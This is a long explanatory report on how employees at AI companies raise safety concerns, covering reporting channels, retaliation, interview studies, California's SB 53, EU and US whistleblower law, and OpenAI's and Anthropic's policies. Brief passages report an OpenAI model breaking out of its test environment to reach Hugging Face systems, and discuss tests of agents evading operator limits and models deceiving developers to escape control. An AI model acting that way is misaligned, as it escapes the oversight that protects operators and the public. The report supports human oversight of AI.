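# Raising AI Safety Concerns Inside Organisations: Reporting Channels, Protection, Incentives and the Measurement of Culture

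## What it takes for an employee to raise an AI safety concern

An AI safety concern is a good-faith belief that an AI system, or a decision about one, could cause serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law or company policy. People who build and test AI systems are often the first to hold such a belief, because they see test results and launch schedules that outsiders don't. Policymakers have started to rely on them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists whistleblower protections and third-party evaluations among the key instruments for making AI companies more transparent. But an employee's knowledge helps only if it reaches someone who can act on it, and many things can prevent that.

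In an invented but ordinary case, an engineer at an AI company helps test a new model before release. The plan allows ten days to test whether the model, working as an agent with computer access, will get around the limits its operators set. On day four, a manager brings the launch forward and stops the tests. The results so far look fine, but the engineer thinks the scenarios that mattered were the hard ones, which the team had scheduled for the second week and had not yet run. The release document describes the testing as complete.

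### The routes open to the engineer

The easiest step is to ask about it, either privately with the manager or in the next team discussion. The answer may quickly resolve the worry, for example if another team has already run the hard scenarios. Whether the engineer asks depends a good deal on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that it is safe to ask questions, disagree and admit mistakes. Because this is a property of the team, it can differ greatly between two groups in the same company under the same policies.

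Colleagues can like each other and still have no practice in disagreeing, so a pleasant atmosphere is not a reliable sign that employees find it easy to raise concerns. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers what had made it easier or harder to act on an ethical concern. Trust, respect and an open door helped, but some respondents found a friendly boss an obstacle. One interviewee found it easier to escalate while working remotely because the distance made him care less about his manager's opinion.

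If the manager dismisses the question, the engineer needs a reporting channel, which is a defined route by which a concern reaches someone obliged to consider it. This could be an internal hotline (now usually a web form), a designated board member or, outside the company, a regulator. The team discussion does not count, because nobody there has to do anything about the concern, and neither does the press, because a journalist is free to ignore the story. Going to the press can still be whistleblowing, which means an insider disclosing wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. By that definition, the engineer who fills in the hotline form is already a whistleblower, though few people would call themselves one at that stage.

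The form may let the engineer choose between an anonymous and a confidential report. The recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it, while the recipient of a confidential report knows the name but must not reveal it. The choice may protect this engineer less than it seems to, because if only five people knew that the tests stopped on day four, the manager can narrow the source to those five in either case.

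What the engineer has to fear is retaliation: any adverse treatment because a person raised a concern, from dismissal to exclusion from projects. The quiet end of that range may be the more realistic worry. One insider at a frontier AI company told the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), in *Call on AI Companies*, that using the official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". The initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, expects most concerns to start inside the company all the same. It cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, whose whistleblower programme pays awards for useful tips: three-quarters of the people who received an award had first tried to deal with the problem internally. (People who tried internally and then gave up are missing from that figure, so it can't show how often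 the internal route works.)

### Why ordinary whistleblowing rules fit AI badly

Stopping a test on day four is probably legal, which puts the engineer outside much of the protection that exists. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), US protections for private-sector workers generally cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and warnings about AI safety mostly fall outside them. The paper gives an example close to the engineer's case. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government body.

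The evidence is also less clear-cut than in accounting fraud, which leaves a false entry in a ledger. The engineer has four days of reassuring results and an opinion about six days of testing that never happened, and a competent colleague could look at the same results and disagree. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) describes a former intern at a large technology company that depended on user engagement. His job was to find evidence of harm so concrete that the company would expect to lose more money by leaving the product alone than by slowing it down. He saw no such evidence in his time there. Other interviewees recommended tools for measuring fairness and were asked what an engineer would naturally ask, whether the pass mark was 80% or 85%, and often nobody had an answer.

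Few people are in a position to judge the concern. The AI Whistleblower Initiative warns that a hotline report may go to a human resources department that does not know what to do with it. The engineer's colleagues are best able to assess the missing six days, but they are working towards the same launch.

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind described these difficulties in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies hold much non-public information about the risks of their systems and have only weak obligations to share it. Without effective government oversight, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company that may be at fault. They considered ordinary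 whistleblower protections inadequate because those cover illegal activity, and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The signatories asked companies to commit to four things:

- No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through a person's vested financial benefits. (A contract term that forbids a person to criticise a present or former employer is a non-disparagement agreement.)
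- A verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has the relevant expertise.
- A culture of open criticism, in which employees may also raise concerns in public so long as they protect trade secrets.
- No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

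In the last request, the signatories claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only while a company has no adequate anonymous process for raising concerns. They accepted that once such a process exists, people should use it first, which gives management a practical reason to build one.

Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names and six signed anonymously. Five still worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and of these only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. All four current OpenAI employees withheld theirs. This shows that they didn't think signing openly was worth the risk, though it doesn't establish that OpenAI would have punished them.

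### The decision as a comparison of costs

A small piece of arithmetic helps to sort out what different remedies do. The engineer should speak if

p × V > r × L + c

where p is the chance that the report changes something, V is the value the engineer puts on that change, r is the chance of retaliation, L is the loss that retaliation would bring, and c is the effort of reporting. Everything is in money, which is crude, but the structure matters more than the units.

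According to Sayidali and colleagues, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, put roughly $2 million in vested equity at risk when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. If L is $2 million and the engineer puts the chance of retaliation at 5%, the expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000. At 1%, it is $20,000.

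Those sums understate how much the engineer must stand to gain, because they have to be divided by p. If the report has a one in ten chance of getting the tests restarted, then, leaving effort aside, restarting them must be worth more than $1 million to the engineer personally when r is 5%, and more than $200,000 when r is 1%. Raising p from 10% to 50% while r stays at 5% also lowers the threshold to $200,000. A company can therefore lower the threshold as much by making reports five times as likely to succeed as by making retaliation one-fifth as likely.

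Effort makes up a larger share of the cost of speaking up as the danger, r, falls. If the effort, c, is valued at $10,000, covering a few weeks of evenings spent writing up the evidence and an hour or two with a lawyer, it adds a tenth to the cost when r is 5% and half when r is 1%.

Each kind of remedy mainly affects different terms. A good channel raises p, because the report reaches someone who can delay a launch, and lowers c, because the engineer does not have to work out whom to tell. Protection against retaliation lowers r. Changes to incentives lower L, for example by ensuring that the company cannot take back an engineer's equity for speaking up. Anonymity, a feature of the channel, also lowers r, but it can lower p if the recipient has no way to ask follow-up questions. If p is zero, the left side is zero, and no amount of protection makes speaking up worthwhile.

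The p and r in the comparison are also beliefs. If the true chance of retaliation is 1% but staff think it is 5%, they will stay silent as often as if it were 5%. Employees have had little information to correct their guesses. In mid-2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative found that none of the major AI companies published data on what happened to reports, and that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy. Many insiders it interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's system, and one felt uncomfortable even asking about it.

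The inequality leaves out several influences, including conscience. Staying silent can be distressing, and one of the engineers who spoke to Widder and colleagues was so distraught over an assignment that he threw up in the parking lot before work. One could add a term for this distress to the left-hand side, and if it were large enough, a person would speak even at p = 0. Loyalty to a manager or a team discourages speaking, while the wish for colleagues' approval can encourage or discourage it. One interviewee felt like an outcast for being the only person in the office with a concern, while another found like-minded people through the staff directory and started a discussion group. People may also stay silent because others know about the problem. If five people know about the shortened test, each may wait for one of the other four to report it. The formula also fits Kokotajlo's choice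 poorly, because he risked the money to keep the right to speak at all, before he had a particular report to make.

### What practitioners told researchers, 2019 to 2022

Nobody has measured p or r directly. The closest evidence comes from interview studies in which practitioners describe what happened when they tried to raise concerns. Three are worth knowing in detail, though their interviews and surveys predate the current generation of AI systems and most of the current rules.

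The oldest study, *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), is based on interviews with 26 practitioners at 19 organisations in late 2019. All of them did some "responsible AI" work, the industry's usual term for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Ali and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mostly with people in AI ethics roles at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and workshops in 2022. Widder and colleagues collected 115 survey responses between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21 of the respondents. Their participants were software engineers of all kinds, few of whom worked at the largest technology companies.

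The three accounts agree fairly well on whether anyone listens. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were friendly and willing until a recommendation threatened a launch date. A former engineer said that no vice-president wanted to back a team that got in the way of somebody's product. Reorganisations made concerns harder to pursue, because the person who had heard a concern might have moved on. The intern mentioned above had three bosses in three months. Most of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied acted only under outside pressure, above all bad press, and many interviewees reported that colleagues could treat the subject as taboo. Some had learned to ask in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out.

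How an organisation responds to a concern depends heavily on how much of its work the concern threatens. Widder and colleagues sort concerns by scope, from a bug, through a feature or a whole product, to the organisation's reason for existing. One engineer reported a possible fault in crane-safety simulations, which led to a big investigation that traced the problem to a data entry error. Another objected to an app that tracked workers' locations and proposed switching the tracking off outside the work site. The proposal was accepted in principle, then refused because it was too much work. The engineer from the crane case also warned a client that rounding map coordinates would wrongly deny people insurance. The client cut him off, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

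The engineer with the shortened test falls between the first case and the second. The closest match in the study is a man who worked on hospital software and thought a rushed update would endanger patients. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not do it. Management then reconsidered whether the update was necessary. This is only one case, and he got that result by refusing to do the work, which puts more pressure on management than a report does.

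The burden on the employee is the best-documented part. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their jobs, and some of the volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. One man interviewed by Ali and colleagues had started the AI ethics work at his company and then left it. He had realised that if a problem surfaced near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to be the whistleblower, and that "there were really no protections in place for me". Participants in Widder and colleagues' study mentioned debts, dependants and immigration status. An engineer on a US work visa who loses a job may have to leave the country, so L can be very large even for someone who owns no equity. A director told one interviewee who had raised a concern in the aid sector that the sector was small and his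 career in it was pretty much over.

These studies don't show how common such experiences are. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had an ethical concern, and they warn against drawing general rates from their results. Selection may also lead studies to understate the problem. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many of those who declined cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the most to lose are probably missing.

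### Whether the picture has changed

The broadest review is *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), which covers 161 empirical studies published between 2019 and August 2025. It finds that awareness has grown and that companies increasingly have formal policies, with mandatory checklists and oversight boards where they used to have statements of principle. But more than 120 of the 161 papers, including recent ones, report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development. The review cites six studies for the more specific finding that leaders push back when the work costs money or delays a launch.

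A count of papers doesn't show how many companies have the problem, and most of the underlying studies are interviews similar to the three above. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research, which gives them good access but also an employer with a stake in the subject. Still, the same complaint has appeared for six years running, which would be unlikely if the new policies had resolved it.

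Survey numbers look somewhat better than the interviews. Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, surveyed 217 software practitioners through an online panel, and 123 of them saw ethical issues in their employer's software. Within that group:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Felt that their opinions on ethical issues had value to the employer | 61% (75 of 123) |
| Could rarely or never intervene | 25% (30 of 121) |
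| Rarely or never told more senior colleagues | 19% (23 of 122) |
| Said that their input rarely or never influenced the product | 27% (31 of 116) |

Most people who saw a problem told someone senior at least some of the time, and most thought this sometimes made a difference. These were general software workers, and the problems ranged from privacy to poor accessibility, few of which would threaten a launch as much as a failed safety test. The most useful result here is that people who gave their views to senior colleagues more often also reported more influence on the product (Spearman's ρ = 0.585). This could be because people speak up when they think it is likely to work, but it could equally be because frequent speakers get more chances to succeed.

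In a 2024 survey of 421 developers, 74% said they would build a feature that restricts certain human freedoms, and more than half had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current employer. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports these findings from a paper by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Some developers might object before building such a feature, so the 74% doesn't measure how many would stay silent, but the researchers describe resistance as potentially "career-limiting". Some employees who only use AI at work also fear reporting problems. HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a survey by Writer, a company that sells an AI platform to businesses, in which 30% of employees thought it unsafe to tell their company about AI tools behaving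 harmfully or unethically, for fear of retaliation.

Some employees stay silent because they have not formed a concern, rather than because they are afraid. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes an organisation whose governance team had put real work into templates, workflows and training, which staff outside the team largely ignored. When the researchers asked a data scientist directly about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. With no concern in mind, nobody had reason to weigh p against r, and a better hotline would have made no difference.

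Some workers have concerns but struggle to raise them. The review by Deng and colleagues covers several studies of data annotators, who label the examples that AI systems learn from. Annotators often work for outside vendors on tight deadlines, with few channels for objecting to labelling instructions they think are biased. What they notice rarely reaches the team that builds the model.

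## What the law requires of reporting channels

Two laws oblige companies to run reporting channels that matter for AI safety. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, has required the largest AI developers to take anonymous reports about catastrophic risk since January 1, 2026. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, which member states carry out through their own laws, makes all but small employers take reports about breaches of EU law, whatever their industry. For someone setting up a channel, the minimum looks like this:

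| | California (SB 53) | European Union (Directive) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must run a channel | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before | Private employers with 50 or more workers |
| Who must be able to use it | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All of the employer's workers |
| Anonymous reports | The channel must accept them | Each member state decides |
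| Confirming receipt | No deadline | Within seven days |
| Telling the reporter what is happening | Every month | Within three months of confirming receipt |
| Telling the leadership | Officers and directors, every quarter | No such rule |
| Telling staff their rights | A permanent posting or a yearly written notice | Clear information on how to report to the authorities |

The California column follows the text of the act in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws.

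### Whom SB 53 covers

The act defines a frontier developer as any company above the computing threshold, and a large frontier developer as one that also passes the revenue threshold. Only large frontier developers must run the anonymous channel. Every frontier developer must tell the relevant staff about their rights, and may not retaliate against them for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent them from making one.

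Outsiders can't be sure which companies these are, because companies publish little about the computing power they use. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a January 2026 analysis by the legal research group LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI company staff published the same month, also named Google and Anthropic among the companies that California and EU law govern. The threshold includes computing power used for later fine-tuning, so the list has probably grown.

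Within a company, the strongest protection goes to "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

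The definition doesn't depend on seniority. A junior engineer who runs tests for loss of control probably qualifies, while one who maintains the servers and hears that the tests stopped early may not. LawAI notes that the wording arguably covers anyone who works on information security, because stolen weights can cause an incident. A narrower reading would cover only the team in charge of catastrophic risks, and courts may have to choose between the two.

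Contractors are outside the act. An earlier version protected large developers' contractors as well as their employees, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. In their report to the governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues had expected wider coverage to improve accountability but also to cost more, because developers might need extra channels and legal arrangements for outsiders. The omission matters because, as LawAI points out, AI companies often hire contractors to test models and look for ways to make them misbehave. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court that the job was really employment, but few people would want to depend on that argument.

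### What an employee may report

A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's activities will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

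LawAI objects that the definition excludes a risk of 49 deaths, as well as a risk of hundreds of deaths spread over separate incidents. The definition also excludes a cyberattack directed by a human, however large. The numerical thresholds are also hard for the person reporting to apply, because they may have good reason to think a model is dangerous but no way to estimate how many people it could hurt.

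Employees who are not "covered" can't rely on this part of the act, but section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with authority to investigate. SB 53 makes that older protection more useful by giving developers new duties, whose suspected violation employees can report. A frontier developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and comply with it.

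These duties could decide the case of the ten-day test that a manager stopped on day four. If a large developer's published framework promises the full ten days, stopping early is a violation, and the engineer who maintains the servers can report it too. If the ten days appear only in an internal plan, cutting them short probably breaks no law. The release document that describes the testing as complete might still break the law if the claim is materially misleading about catastrophic risk and the company can't show that it was reasonable and made in good faith. It therefore helps a junior engineer with such a worry to read the company's public promises first.

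### Turning SB 53's duties into a working channel

The act requires the company to send an anonymous reporter monthly updates on the status of the investigation and any action the company has taken. A one-way web form is not enough, because the reporter needs a case number or a private mailbox to read the updates.

A company must share quarterly reports with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share a report with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in it. The law still allows the company to share it with that person, so a careful designer of the reporting channel would block the accused person's access.

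The act requires the process to be "reasonable" but doesn't specify who should run it. LawAI worries about a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive whom a report might accuse. The act also doesn't expressly stop a company from trying to identify the author of an anonymous report. Restricting the channel to covered employees makes that easier, because it leaves fewer possible authors. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, a January 2026 assessment by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, found no such restriction in OpenAI's policy, but it also found no explicit commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports.

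A frontier developer can give staff the notice in one of two ways. It can keep a notice on permanent display in every workplace, give new covered employees the same information, and repeat it periodically for remote workers. Or it can send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and make sure they acknowledge it, which leaves better evidence that they received it.

A covered employee who believes in good faith that there is a danger or violation may use the anonymous channel, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee had "reasonable cause to believe" this. LawAI notes that someone could use the channel as the act intends, lose their anonymity, suffer retaliation and have no claim under the act.

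### What happens after retaliation in California

Suppose a covered employee reports a danger and then gets a bad performance rating. In court, the employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the rating. If the employee does so, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have given the same rating for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees a great deal, since the company holds most of the records that could settle the question.

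While the case is pending, a court can also issue a temporary order requiring the company to stop or undo the retaliation if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. In deciding, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover reasonable attorney's fees.

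The state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for violating whistleblower protections, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's transparency rules. A $10,000 fine is 0.002% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so deterrence has to come mostly from the threat of a lawsuit.

A report to the state may also result in no action. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, which lowers the chance, p, that reporting a danger in such cases changes anything. From January 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the covered employees' reports that the office has reviewed, which should at least show whether employees use this channel.

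### The European Union

The Directive protects far more kinds of people than SB 53. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, former staff and job applicants, along with colleagues or relatives who might suffer for a person's report. The employer must keep the reporter's identity confidential, whether or not national law requires it to accept anonymous reports. If a reporter suffers a detriment, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer proves it had other, justified grounds.

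Reporters may go straight to a public authority without trying the internal channel first. They may also go public, which SB 53 does not expressly protect even in an emergency, if one of these conditions holds:

- They have already reported to an authority, and nobody took appropriate action in time.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.
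- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would bring retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

The Directive's main limit is that it protects only reports about breaches of EU law. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extended it to breaches of that act from August 2, 2026. The Directive's definition of a breach is fairly broad and includes conduct that is technically lawful but defeats the purpose of the rules.

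The AI Act also applies to more models than SB 53. According to Kodama and Chen, its safety requirements bind any company that has deployed a model in the EU if that model was trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European AI Office, which supervises such models, can waive these requirements. They include evaluating the model and reducing serious risks, so a company that skips safety tests may be in breach even if it never promised to run them.

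Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI but not Meta, have also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the act. Signatories promise to maintain channels for raising concerns and to tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year. They also promise not to retaliate against people who give authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, even if no law has been broken. The Code recommends that evaluators have at least twenty business days of access to a model before release, so a test cut from ten days to four would fall well short.

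The AI Office runs an online reporting tool that insiders can use to bypass their company. It opened in November 2025, about nine months before the Directive's protection extended to the AI Act, so anyone who used it before then took a greater risk than people who use it now.

### New York and federal law

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is broadly similar to SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a safety incident. New York's general whistleblower law matters more for the person raising a concern. According to LawAI, it covers both employees and contractors, and applies to legal violations and to dangers to public health and safety, including a danger of significant harm to only one person.

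The federal Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report violations of securities law. It covers an AI safety concern only if the company may also have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about its testing.

Legal protection can depend on the order in which a person reports. The property company Digital Realty fired Paul Somers, a vice-president, after he told senior management, but not the Securities and Exchange Commission, about suspected securities violations. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation did not cover him, because the statute defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the commission. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act does protect internal reports at listed companies, but it requires a complaint to the Labor Department within 180 days, and Somers had missed that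 deadline.

The ruling puts a cautious employee in an odd position, because companies generally want to hear about a problem first. AIWI reports that internal reporters account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most people report internally before they go anywhere else, so they would make up most of the cases even if internal reporting were no more dangerous than going to a regulator. It is sensible to see a lawyer before making a serious report, including an internal one, as both AIWI and Kodama and Chen recommend.

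### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on May 15 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees, former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the attorney general or Congress. As in California, they would have to show only that the report contributed to the retaliation. Successful claimants could get their jobs back, double back pay and compensation. Companies could not use contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration.

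Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used this wording for decades to protect government employees who report "substantial and specific" dangers, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before those employees may speak. For an AI employee, this test would be much easier to meet than California's threshold of 50 casualties.

The most detailed criticism comes from the bill's supporters. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) object most strongly to its wording on a failure to respond appropriately. The employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company dealt with it badly, while the company could defend almost any response as appropriate. If the manager who stopped the tests had promised to "monitor the model closely after launch", the engineer might spend years in court arguing whether that was enough.

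The bill also doesn't cover reports of state-law violations, although most of the rules written specifically for frontier AI are state rules. An employee who told a federal agency that a developer had broken SB 53, for example, would have no federal protection for that report. The bill excludes researchers at independent testing organisations too, if they have no contract of their own with the developer. Gitau and colleagues would extend it to anyone with access to a system under a written agreement.

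They want the law to mention equity explicitly, because courts disagree about whether back pay includes shares that have not yet vested. If an engineer earns $300,000 a year in salary and $700,000 in vesting shares, double back pay for a lost year is $600,000 if a court counts only salary and $2 million if it counts both. They also propose fining companies up to 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, protecting visa status, and presuming that any adverse action within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

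The bill has made little progress despite its support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had written in its favour to the chairman of the committee responsible for it. In June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, still showed no action since the bill's referral to that committee. The same month, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A text of the defence bill dated December 8, 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had a blank for the bill number, so anyone hoping to rely on the amendment would need to check that it is in the act that finally passes.

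A third proposal could both add and remove protection. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a June discussion draft from Rep. Obernolte's office, has a section against retaliation. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws for three years. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so whether California's anonymous channel would survive depends on how Congress words the override.

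### One concern in Texas, California and Ireland

A version of the shortened test with no possible breach shows how the rules differ in practice. The ten days appeared only in an internal plan, the company correctly reported four in the release document, and the tests it ran satisfy the regulators. Three people at the company still think the model might escape its operators' control and hurt someone: a contractor in Texas, a test engineer employed in California and an engineer employed in Ireland.

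The contractor in Texas has almost no legal protection. SB 53 protects employees under California law, and Dodd-Frank does not apply because there is no securities violation. The Texas Whistleblower Act covers only public employees. Texas courts let employees sue if an employer fires them solely for refusing to commit a crime, but nobody has asked this contractor to commit one. The company can decline to renew the contract. Grassley's bill would help if the contractor could show that the company had failed to respond appropriately.

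The test engineer in California is probably a covered employee, and if the company is a large frontier developer, she can use its anonymous channel. To be protected from retaliation, she would need reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Missing tests are a good reason to worry but weak evidence of any specific danger. A colleague outside the safety team would be worse off, because section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation and there isn't one.

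The engineer in Ireland is in the best position, mainly because Irish law goes further than the Directive requires. Ireland's Protected Disclosures Act covers reports based on a reasonable belief that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no law has been broken, and it sets no minimum number of victims. An employer with 50 or more workers must give this engineer a reporting channel, confirm receipt of a report within seven days and provide feedback within three months. The act also covers contractors, so the Texan would have had much the same protection in Dublin. The act would help less if the engineer feared that the model would steal money, because the health and safety ground covers only physical or mental harm to people.

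An employer with staff in all three places can give the contractor some of what the law does not by opening its reporting channel to contractors and promising not to retaliate against them. The promise should go into the contract, because AIWI warns that a company policy creates an enforceable right only if it does so explicitly and no contract disclaims it.

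## Designing the channel: from first report to decision

The statutes leave most of the design to the company. A company can meet every legal requirement and still send a complaint about a launch to the person who approved it, or take a month to answer a question that is only relevant for a week. Two AI companies have published enough about their channels to show how they handled such choices.

OpenAI (2026) issued a revised Raising Concerns Policy on January 12. It divides reports into misconduct, which the company investigates, and AI safety concerns, which get a review of whether the right people made the decision with enough information. Anthropic's published rules are narrower. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, sets up a channel for reports that the company is breaking the framework. Anthropic first published a separate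 policy on such reports in December 2025. The July 8, 2026 version of the framework has different rules on who receives them, which the table below follows.

We can judge a channel's design by how well it would serve the engineer whose manager brought a launch forward and stopped a ten-day test on day four, so nobody ran the hardest scenarios.

| | OpenAI: misconduct | OpenAI: AI safety concern | Anthropic: noncompliance |
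|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the skipped tests if | Skipping them broke the law, or someone broke company policy on purpose | The engineer believes in good faith that the model could cause harm | The scaling policy required them |
| Who receives the report | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, Security or the hotline | Colleagues in normal discussion, then Compliance or the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or an executive who does not report to that officer |
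| Acknowledgement | Within two business days, as an aim | No deadline | No deadline |
| News for the reporter | An update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances | A notice when the review ends, with no deadline | No promise in the scaling policy |
| Question to answer | Did someone break a law or policy? | Did the right people decide with enough information? | Did the company break its scaling policy? |
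| What the board hears | Serious allegations may go to the Audit Committee | Some concerns may go to the Safety and Security Committee | A quarterly update covering all reports, and prompt notice of a confirmed one with a material safety risk |
| Appeal | None stated | None stated | None stated |

Two general standards, neither specific to AI, are useful for comparison. ISO 37002, *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), gives guidelines for any organisation and divides the work into receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding a report. *Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Terracol, 2022) summarises twenty principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International.

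### What people may report, and who may report it

A company can accept reports of broken rules only, or reports of anything that could cause harm. The narrow scope is easier to run, because an investigator can compare what happened with a written rule and reach a finding. But many dangerous decisions about AI break no rule, and a narrow scope makes people do legal analysis before they speak. Both standards use the broad scope. ISO counts any act or omission that can cause harm as wrongdoing, even if the harm has not happened yet, and Terracol uses almost the same test. If staff keep asking whether something "counts" before they describe it, the scope is probably too narrow or too complicated.

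OpenAI's scope is broad, but it is hard to tell whether the skipped tests count as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI gives noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its rules for assessing severe risks from its models, as an example of a safety concern. It also classes intentional violations of its policies on safe testing as misconduct. So the engineer may get an investigation and a 30-day update only if the manager knew about the rule, and the engineer can't see what the manager knew. Breaking the law is misconduct whatever the intent, and SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so even an unintentional breach of the framework might be misconduct. The simplest fix would be to apply the misconduct deadlines to every report until someone has classified it. In the meantime, the engineer should name the rule and include any evidence that the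 manager knew about it.

At Anthropic, the same report might not qualify for the anonymous channel. Anthropic lists three routes for employees: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for violations of the scaling policy. If the ten days appeared only in an internal plan, the engineer's report probably belongs in the forum, and Anthropic has published no promise to investigate posts there. A report about a test that the company had promised under SB 53 might not qualify either, because Anthropic complies with that law through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), other internal policies cover other violations, but Anthropic had not published them. One of them may well give this engineer a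 suitable channel, but outsiders can't check without seeing the policies.

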